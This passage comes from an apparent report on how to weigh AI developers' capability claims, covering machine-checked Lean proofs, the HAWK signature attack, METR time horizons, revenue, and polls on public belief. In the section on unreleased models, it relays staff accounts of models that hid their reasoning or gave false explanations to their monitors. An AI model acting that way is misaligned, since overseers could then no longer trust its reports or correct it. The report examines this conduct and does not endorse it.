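Anthropic made a bigger forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research noted the forecast and worried that the company would be slow to admit it if it turned out to be wrong. As of December 2026, the forecast period hasn't ended. AI has produced mathematics of that standard, but the forecast was for most disciplines.

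### Flattering figures in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is much more careful than Weil's post or Amodei's interview, but several of its most striking figures are hard to interpret without their footnotes. For example, to test research judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn and had its models suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the work had turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, 64% of the time.

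The article warns that this isn't a fair comparison, since it uses moments when the human did badly. According to a footnote, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time in 127 moments when the human had chosen well. Someone who saw only the chart, headed "Can the model pick a better next step than the human?", could easily conclude that the model had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

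Productivity figures have a similar problem. The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they got about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought this estimate was somewhat high too.

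金融界 reports that by the third quarter, code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If both figures count code in the same way, output rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Anthropic's engineers are very unlikely to have become five times as useful in that time. The number may well be correct, but it is no longer a good measure of how much work people are getting done.

Independent research gives a reason for the difference. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 companies to study the effects of adopting AI coding tools. Programmers became more productive at coding, but their companies' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, checking the code caused the delay, because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Anthropic has also found that human review is slowing its work. These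 delays limit the models' economic benefit, but they give no reason to doubt that the models can write the code.

### Invented capability or early announcement

There is some evidence that developers have claimed abilities their models did not have. OpenAI staff said GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems, and a Google video appeared to show Gemini holding a conversation, but neither had happened. Experiments with identical models on LMArena also show that a company could climb the rankings without improving its model.

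There is stronger evidence that developers usually exaggerate something real. Each of these cases involved a working model, and no one found hidden workers producing its answers. o3 was much better at mathematics than its predecessors, although less so than OpenAI's headline suggested. Google later released what it had staged, and Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code. Developers typically erred by announcing an ability too early, or by showing it under unusually good conditions and saying too little about them.

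That still misleads people. A business that bought a voice assistant in 2023 because of the Gemini video would not have been helped by a suitable one arriving in 2025. Excusing a false claim because it later came true is also risky, since nobody could have known at the time that it would.

The frontier developers' claims were corrected faster, which is more reassuring. The charges against Nate's founder required prosecutors with access to internal documents, but Bloom corrected Weil almost at once, Olson only had to ask Google how it had made its video, and LMArena's users could compare Meta's two models for themselves. However, these are cases that outsiders were able to check, so we can't infer from them how often developers exaggerate about internal figures or private tests, where a false claim could last much longer.

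How skeptical a reader should be therefore depends on the kind of statement. Redwood Research distrusts Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks but believes specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that come with its models. Anthropic has more safeguards against errors in those documents. That rule would have protected a reader from Weil's post and Google's video, but it would not have been enough for o3 or Llama 4, whose published scores were precise. To judge those scores, a reader also needed to know whether the tested model was the one released, how much computing power it used, how many versions the developer had tried and who had access to the answers.

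This record justifies doubting an announcement until the conditions behind it are clear, but it gives much less reason to think the models are mostly hype.

### Stronger models that the public can't use

Developers' public products can also make AI look weaker than it is. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the companies were struggling to make these models safe enough to release, and that some staff wanted to stop training new ones.

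Much of what the staff said would make poor advertising, though a skeptic could reasonably suspect a sales pitch. "Too powerful to release" flatters a company's product, the sources were anonymous, and Anthropic had only recently sold shares to the public. But the staff also described models that hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to the people monitoring them, and they feared that executives would put profits before safety. The companies' replies were also fairly sober. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic warned that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

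The best evidence doesn't depend on these sources. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can examine the proof without access to the model. It shows that at least one unreleased system could do something extraordinary, though not how reliably it works or how it would perform at other tasks.

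The o3 episode was an early, milder example of the same gap, since the version OpenAI tested in December 2024 was stronger than the one it released the following April. A customer who tried the released model would have been right to think the announcement overstated its performance, but would have underestimated what OpenAI could already do with more computing power. Someone who discounts developers' claims should therefore be careful about assuming that the products on sale show the limit of what AI can do.

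## Checking capability evidence that marketing cannot produce

Readers who discount what frontier developers say still need a way to judge the models. By Bayes' rule, the best evidence is the kind that would be very unlikely to exist if the models were weak, however much a developer wanted to impress people. The strongest example is a proof that anyone can recheck on their own computer. Results that led outsiders to act against their own interests come next, followed by models that people can download and test themselves. Measurements by independent organisations require some trust in those organisations. Revenue is hard to fake in a securities filing, but it is the least direct evidence of what a model can do.

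### How a machine-checked proof works

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which can take experts months, and they sometimes miss mistakes. A machine-checked proof is one whose every step a computer program has verified. OpenAI and Anthropic have published many of theirs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. Checking such a proof involves four steps:

1. Someone states the theorem in Lean, with an exact definition of every term.
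2. The prover, which may be a person or an AI, writes a proof in the same language.
3. Lean's kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book, describes the kernel as a program with only the minimum machinery for this job.
4. The person checking asks Lean to list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind the theorem. It should list no more than three, all standard in Lean's logic.

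The last step catches unfinished proofs. Lean lets authors fill a gap with the word "sorry", but The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that any such gap shows up as an extra axiom.

The prover's honesty doesn't matter because the kernel checks only the proof's steps, not where they came from. Similarly, anyone can check a completed sudoku without knowing who filled it in.

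A dishonest prover could still try to trick the software, or prove something easier than the advertised theorem. Lean's guide therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. The reviewer writes the theorem statement themselves. Comparator then runs the prover's code in an isolated environment and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

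The software has had bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs that a malicious program could have used to pass off a false theorem as proved. Patrick Hulin found one with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not affect comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The other did affect comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), but a separately written checker called nanoda did not share it. To exploit either bug, an AI developer would have had to put deliberately deceptive code into a file it was inviting anyone to inspect.

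A more common problem is that Lean checks the formal theorem, not the accompanying paper. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, says the main danger is that the theorem is mistranslated, so Lean verifies something the author didn't intend. Even if the formal theorem is right, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that proof in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the theorem passed although the original proof was wrong.

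This is a serious problem for mathematicians who want to learn from the paper. It matters less for judging what a model can do, since producing a valid proof of a hard theorem is impressive even if the accompanying paper has errors.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI published a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known conjectures in computer science. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic problem consisting of a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition involves up to three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try, which for 100 variables is about 10³⁰.

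In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized that there is some constant c, greater than zero, such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2 to the power cn steps. Researchers later proved that many other problems are also hard if the hypothesis is true.

Refuting it takes only one algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm has this exponent, leaving aside constants and a less important factor:

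n × log log n / √(log n)

Dividing by n leaves log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any c, the algorithm therefore eventually needs fewer steps than the hypothesis allows, so the hypothesis is false. But the ratio shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and again ignoring constants, it is still one-half when n is 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number.

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the paper with the Lean files and reports that they differ slightly. The Lean proof has the square of log log n where the paper has log log n. The ratio still shrinks to zero with the squared term, so the Lean proof refutes the hypothesis by itself, but it doesn't verify the paper's sharper figure.

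People still had to check that the Lean theorem meant what OpenAI said it did. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, did so within a day of the announcement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider judged that the theorem correctly states the intended result with the weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that the best algorithm in OpenAI's paper tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large, so the algorithm has no practical use.

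The algorithm's uselessness hardly weakens it as evidence about AI, because the hard part was finding any algorithm of this kind, which nobody had managed in 27 years. Human experts also examined the result quickly. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported a month later, in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written an elementary proof in 18 pages.

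### What a proof leaves out

Anyone who remembers Nate may wonder whether people secretly wrote the proof. Lean can't settle that, because its kernel would also accept a proof written by a human. But there are practical reasons to doubt it. OpenAI would have needed mathematicians who could settle a famous problem and were willing to give up the credit. It would have needed to do this repeatedly, since it published hundreds of AI-generated results that month. Anthropic also posted its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on October 16 without human input, so two rival companies would both have had to hide human work.

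People outside the companies can also see some of this ability in the models they use. Mazor and Pass said the main ideas in their paper were their own, but called ChatGPT "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches to the proof.

A published proof is evidence that a model can solve a problem, but not that it does so reliably, because published proofs leave out the failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, put the cost of the model's output at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison took this to mean less than $2,000 per problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them (Willison 2026). If the model had failed on 49 problems for every one it solved, at $2,000 each, every solution would have cost $100,000.

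### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, the US standards agency NIST advanced it to the third round of a competition for new standards (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round*, 2026).

On July 28, a researcher posted an attack on HAWK to NIST's public mailing list and credited it to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company's newsletter. Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June, so they had weeks to consider it before the public post.

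Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that Mythos found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited. This cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and the designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would have removed most of HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

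The withdrawal is strong evidence because the designers had a strong incentive to find fault with the attack. They could also test it easily, because it came as code that runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK they had published as a challenge (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key.

On the same day, Anthropic announced another result, which was much harder to check. Mythos had improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. The improved attack still requires about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it. Mythos produced the method in a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Readers should have believed the HAWK result sooner, even though both announcements came from the same company.

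Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, was impressed by Claude's contribution but warned against exaggerating it. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one, thinks only a modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Claude therefore seems to have completed a line of research that experts had begun, which is an impressive ability but a narrower one than finding the right direction.

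The designers' reaction confirms that the attack works, but it doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic says the researcher who worked with Mythos was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is Anthropic's own account.

### Models anyone can run

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it acquired during training. Anyone who runs the downloaded model can rule out hidden workers and can test it on questions written after the download, so contamination can't explain the right answers. The developer also can't substitute a different version for the test, as Meta did with Llama 4.

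These open-weight models are close behind the best models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that, on December 3, the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

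Open-weight models therefore set a minimum for what frontier models can do. A skeptic who confirms that Kimi can fix a complicated bug has good reason to believe that leading closed models can do similar work, because businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic for their models when they could download Kimi for free.

The estimates of the gap rely on benchmarks, and developers can train models specifically to do well on them. If makers of open-weight models do this more than others, the real gap is larger than it appears. The biggest models also need expensive hardware. A model with a trillion weights needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per weight, far more than an ordinary laptop has.

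Most people will find it easier to subscribe to a closed model and give it work they know how to judge. This is a weaker test, since the developer controls the service, but it's much better than relying on headlines. Cryptography Engineering complains that people who think the models are dumb have mostly seen Google's free search answers, while far better models cost $20.

### METR's time horizons

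METR's time horizons can show how fast models in general are improving, which a person can't learn by trying out a model on their own work. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

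Suppose a model completes 80% of tasks that take a person two hours, 50% of those that take eight hours and 20% of those that take 32. Its time horizon is eight hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That length is how long a person would take, and the model may finish in minutes. No one can safely leave an eight-hour job to it, because it will fail half the time.

METR uses the 50% threshold partly because it can estimate the time horizon more precisely there than at a threshold near 100%, where a few faulty tasks can change the estimate a lot. Requiring more reliability makes the horizon much shorter. In METR's original study of March 2025, the best model had a 50% time horizon of about an hour but an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

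Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November 2026, 20 months after the one-hour result. That is a doubling every 4.2 months on average, though the comparison is rough because METR had introduced new and harder tasks. METR estimates that the current doubling time is about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. Progress was slower before. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025 and 185 days in 2024.

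Individual estimates can be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long those would take people, and the model could already do most of the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought that forecast was much too low. The November figure was 27 hours, fairly close to the original forecast, although METR measured it on different tasks.

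The tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in coding and mathematics than in work where success is hard to judge quickly. METR's November update therefore included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to review. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of 27 hours on software is weak evidence of how a model would handle a day of management or scientific planning.

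METR can test public models without much help from their developers, but measuring what happens inside a company is harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research and concludes that progress was roughly twice as fast as before. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but the assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see. That judgement is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but much weaker evidence than a Lean file.

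### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale. It estimates each test's difficulty from how well various models do on it, then gives each model the score that best fits all its results. This lets readers compare an old model with a new one even if the two took mostly different tests.

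Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from 169, and Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain amounted to roughly four months of progress at that pace.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had earlier.

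Combining tests reduces the damage from one contaminated or misreported score. It helps less if developers train their models to do well on benchmarks in general, because all the scores would then rise faster than performance on ordinary work. METR's time horizons share some of this weakness. But the two organisations use different methods, and both have found rapid improvement, which would be surprising if the models were hardly getting better.

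### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) took the figure from a securities filing. Investors can sue over false figures in such a filing, and executives can go to prison for them. Fraud is still possible, as WorldCom showed, but these penalties make the figure far more reliable than a claim in a launch video.

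Revenue mainly shows demand. Customers may pay because a model does excellent work, because their competitors are paying, or because a chief executive has promised shareholders an AI strategy. Many companies might buy a tool this year and cancel it next year. Revenue also doesn't distinguish a model that does something remarkable from one that does something routine at a good price.

Anthropic's revenue growth counts against the idea that the marketing has nothing behind it. The company's operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, or about 3% of revenue, so it was not attracting customers by giving its models away. Such growth is also hard to sustain if the product disappoints people, especially when individual subscribers can cancel at any time. Rising renewals from experienced customers would be better evidence than total sales, because those customers have seen the results.

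### Reliability and usefulness

Readers can accept all of this evidence and still doubt that AI is reliable or that it has made companies more productive, and other good evidence supports those doubts.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested the reliability of 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers built these from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When each model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question, the average for those five fell to 86%. Small error rates add up over repeated attempts, so a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt would get five in a row right only about 86% of the time.

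Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with text. A model may therefore be very dependable when reading the text of a contract but less dependable when reading a photograph of it. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail. A model's worst performance usually matters more to someone deciding whether to let it act unsupervised.

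The best-known evidence against AI's usefulness comes from METR itself. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 programmers to work on large software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

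In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up study that used later tools. Programmers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought they probably understated the speedup, because many programmers had refused to take part, or had withheld certain tasks, rather than risk having to work without AI. Those may well have been the people and tasks that AI helped most.

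The 2025 slowdown therefore no longer reflects how AI coding tools perform. But the study still shows that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, even when they use it every day. That is a good reason to be wary of surveys in which staff estimate their own productivity, including Anthropic's poll of its research staff.

AI's effects on the whole economy are also small so far. Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% counting the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI, not from using it. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". We would expect this if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, but also if AI were not very useful, so it doesn't favour either explanation.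 It's also weak evidence about capability because many of the strongest models were only a few months old.

### Checking a new claim

A reader can check most capability announcements in five steps:

1. Write down exactly what the developer says the model did, and under what conditions.
2. Look for something that outsiders can check, such as a proof, running code or a model they can use. If there is nothing yet, wait.
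3. Find out who has checked it and which part they checked.
4. List what still rests on the developer's word, including human help and failed attempts.
5. Decide whether the result is evidence of capability, reliability, a working product or economic benefit.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement is a good test case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that it can.

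The claim was narrower than many readers would have assumed. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that the result concerns a fluid that starts at rest. Such a fluid needs a push, so the proof includes a smooth outside force. The official prize problem allows this, but a result with no force would be stronger. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published a force-free result in November, with a great deal of help from AI.

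Readers could not check the result on the day OpenAI announced it. The Next Web reported that the company had described it on a press call without publishing the proof. A careful reader would have waited a day, until OpenAI released a paper and a Lean version of the proof that anyone could run.

Lean has verified the theorem but not every argument in the paper. Bastounis and his co-authors don't dispute the theorem, but when they compared the paper with the Lean proof, they found that the paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. Mathematicians still need to read the paper carefully before relying on its intermediate results.

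Several parts of the story depend on OpenAI's own statements. It says about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the company has also faced questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from a human idea and the result is weaker evidence of originality, though they would still have had to turn that idea into a complete proof.

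The announcement is therefore very strong evidence that an unreleased model, with enormous computing power, could prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It doesn't show how often the model fails on problems of similar difficulty, or what customers would get from the models OpenAI sells. The proof also doesn't make fluid simulations faster or more accurate.

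## Finding out how exposures change public belief

Most people form their opinions of AI by using chatbots and reading about it, including stories about companies like Builder.ai, rather than by checking Lean proofs or downloading model weights. Polls from 2025 and 2026 found widespread distrust and worry, but fewer people thought AI was overrated. The polls offer little evidence that the scandals caused either attitude.

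### Distrust, fear and disbelief

People who call themselves skeptical of AI may distrust the companies that sell it, expect it to do harm, or believe that it can't do much. Only the last of these is the broad conclusion. It is hard to reconcile with some of the most common fears about AI, because people who expect AI to take their job usually think it could do the job, though some expect their employer to replace them with software that does it badly.

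Pollsters often use "skeptical" for all of these attitudes. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) called Americans "deeply skeptical of AI". They were describing expectations of harm, since more people expected AI to have a bad effect than a good one, and majorities thought it was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk. In a YouGov poll of March 2025, 44% of respondents picked "skeptical" from a list of feelings about advances in AI, but the answer doesn't show what they were skeptical of. Boredom can also be mistaken for disbelief. In a survey of 2,000 adults reported by Scripps News, 54% were getting tired of hearing about AI, but more of them saw it positively (40%) than negatively (30%).

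What people have in mind when a pollster says "AI" also matters. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), Americans most commonly think first of chatbots, while about one in ten think of robots and science fiction. Their poll answers are therefore more relevant to frontier models than if they were picturing shopping apps or checkout cameras.

### Experiments on false claims and labels

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, tested how consumers react on learning that a company lied about using AI. They asked 401 American adults to imagine buying cover from PWXL, a fictitious health insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. A few months later in the story, the customer fell ill and PWXL paid less than expected. The customer then learned whether the company had really used AI to calculate the payment. About 100 people read each of the four versions and rated their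 attitude to PWXL from 1 to 7, with these average results:

| | PWXL said it used AI | PWXL said it did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| It did use AI | 2.49 (honest) | 2.12 (false denial) |
| It did not use AI | 2.44 (false claim) | 3.39 (honest) |

The researchers compared each lie with the honest version of the same statement. Falsely claiming to use AI made almost no difference to the rating (2.44 against 2.49), whereas falsely denying it lowered the rating from 3.39 to 2.12. Willingness to renew the policy followed a similar pattern. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that consumers now expect companies to exaggerate their AI, but suspect something sinister when a company hides it.

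Two of the four insurers used no AI and differed only in what they had said about it. The honest one scored 3.39 and the one that falsely claimed to use AI scored 2.44, so the false claim appears to have lowered PWXL's score by almost a full point. However, the insurer that truthfully said it used AI scored just as badly. The simplest explanation is that people disliked a health insurer for having anything to do with AI, and that the lie itself had little additional effect.

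The experiment measured opinions of one invented company, in an industry that participants already rated poorly. It also measured attitudes toward AI in general, but only to control for participants' existing views, so it can't show whether learning about the lie changed anyone's view of what AI can do.

Other experiments have tested what an AI label does while people still believe it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), von Felten, Müller and Schöning at the University of St. Gallen had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. Each student did this under three conditions. In one, the researchers gave the mouse no special description. In another, they said that predictive AI was correcting the cursor's path, and they staged a small setup error to make this believable. In the third, they strapped a fake sensor to the student's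 hand and said that AI was adjusting the mouse to signals from the body.

The study relied on Fitts' law, which relates the time people need to hit a target to its distance (D) and width (W). The difficulty of a target, in bits, is:

log₂(2D / W)

A target 1 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of log₂(32), or 5 bits. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives a score that combines speed and accuracy.

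Before each round, the students predicted how well they would do compared with the other conditions, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). Their predictions averaged 3.61 for the plain mouse, 5.57 for the predictive AI and 5.64 for the fake sensor. Their actual scores were 5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second, which are too close to tell apart. Their ratings of effort and ease of use did not reliably differ either, although in interviews some described the predictive AI as smoother or faster. None of the students suspected a trick, even though nearly all studied technical subjects.

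A false AI label raised expectations a great deal without improving anything. But the researchers revealed the deception only after the last measurement, so their results don't show what people believe after learning that a label was false.

Von Felten and his co-authors also summarise earlier work on labels. Leffrang and Müller (2023) described an ordinary statistical model as AI, which changed how people perceived it but not how far they followed its advice. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla cite the same study as finding that consumers trust software less when it carries an AI label. Both summaries can be right, because people can say they trust an adviser less and still take its advice. Langer and colleagues found that the label "AI" made a system seem more competent than the label "computer" did, but in some uses also less fair and less trustworthy. This is good evidence that people can trust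 a system less while believing it is more capable.

Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment in which negative descriptions of a fake AI system failed to lower people's expectations of it. If that holds more widely, bad publicity may lower belief in AI less than praise raises it. But the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a fraud case in the news, because it tested only a few discouraging sentences in a laboratory.

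### When distrust spreads to other companies

Marketing researchers call it spillover when a scandal at one company damages others. Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?*, found that a scandal is more likely to hurt a whole product category if the guilty brand is typical of that category, and more likely to hurt a particular competitor if the two brands are similar. They also found that a competitor's denial helps if spillover has already occurred but can backfire if it hasn't, presumably because the denial gives people an idea they didn't have.

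One well-studied example is the 2015 scandal over Volkswagen's cheating on pollution tests for its diesel cars. Bachmann and colleagues, in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated that the scandal also reduced American sales of other German makes, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Greenwashing can also spread distrust. In experiments by Wang, Ma and Bai (2020), one brand's greenwashing made people less willing to buy green products from other brands in the same industry.

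These findings suggest that Nate's exposure would have damaged trust in other shopping apps and AI start-ups more than trust in OpenAI or Google. Most people's typical example of AI is a chatbot, and a small company's tool for filling in checkout forms is not much like one. Builder.ai resembled the frontier developers a little more, because it sold an assistant that supposedly wrote software. By the same reasoning, a proven fraud at OpenAI could damage trust in the whole industry.

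This research measured sales, attitudes to brands and willingness to buy, so none of it shows that spillover makes people stop believing in an industry's abilities. A driver who decided against a BMW after the Volkswagen scandal could still have thought that German engineers built good cars, and a business that stops buying from AI start-ups may still believe that the best models are very capable.

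### What polls find about trust and harm

Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Both questions are about responsible conduct, so someone could give the most distrustful answer because they think the technology is powerful.

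Questions about trusting AI itself are harder to interpret. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, which might mean that they doubt its answers or fear its effects. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked more specifically about AI-generated information in March, and 76% thought they could trust it only some of the time or hardly ever. These respondents doubted AI's reliability, but they could still think it is capable of a great deal.

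Many people also expect AI to do harm. In the Pew survey, 40% of adults thought AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% thought the effect would be positive. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade.

Three polls in 2026 found that similar shares of people thought AI was moving too fast. The share was 63% in the Pew survey in February and 65% in an Economist poll by YouGov (2026) that ended on June 1. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% in an October survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Some respondents may have been objecting to how quickly companies put AI into products, regardless of what it can do. But about eight in ten people in the October poll also said it was extremely or very important for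 the government to keep AI under human control, which suggests they did not think the technology was fake.

### What polls find about capability

YouGov came closest to measuring directly how capable people think AI is when it asked 1,110 adult citizens in July 2026 to compare AI with people.

| Compared with people, AI is | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| At thinking (the average person) | 33% | 29% |
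| At answering factual questions | 44% | 18% |
| At complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| At questions that require creativity | 25% | 37% |

The results for thinking and complex reasoning are close to ties, given the margin of error of about four points. Another 25% said AI and the average person were about equally good at thinking, so a majority rated AI as at least equal. The 29% who rated it worse don't necessarily accept the broad conclusion, because a machine could be worse than the average person at thinking and still be very useful.

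Some answers probably reflected opinions of politicians and parties more than of AI. Respondents were far more likely to call AI a better thinker than Donald Trump (52%) than a worse one (19%), and the result for Joe Biden was similar. Democrats and Republicans were each more inclined to say that AI was smarter than the other party. The questions about facts, reasoning and creativity are more informative about views of AI because they name no politicians.

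Gallup's results suggest that belief in AI's capability has grown while opinion of its effects has stayed poor. In 2023, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% in 2026. Over the same period, the share who said AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the shift was toward saying AI is about as good as a person. Overall, people still thought AI was worse at every task Gallup asked about in both years.

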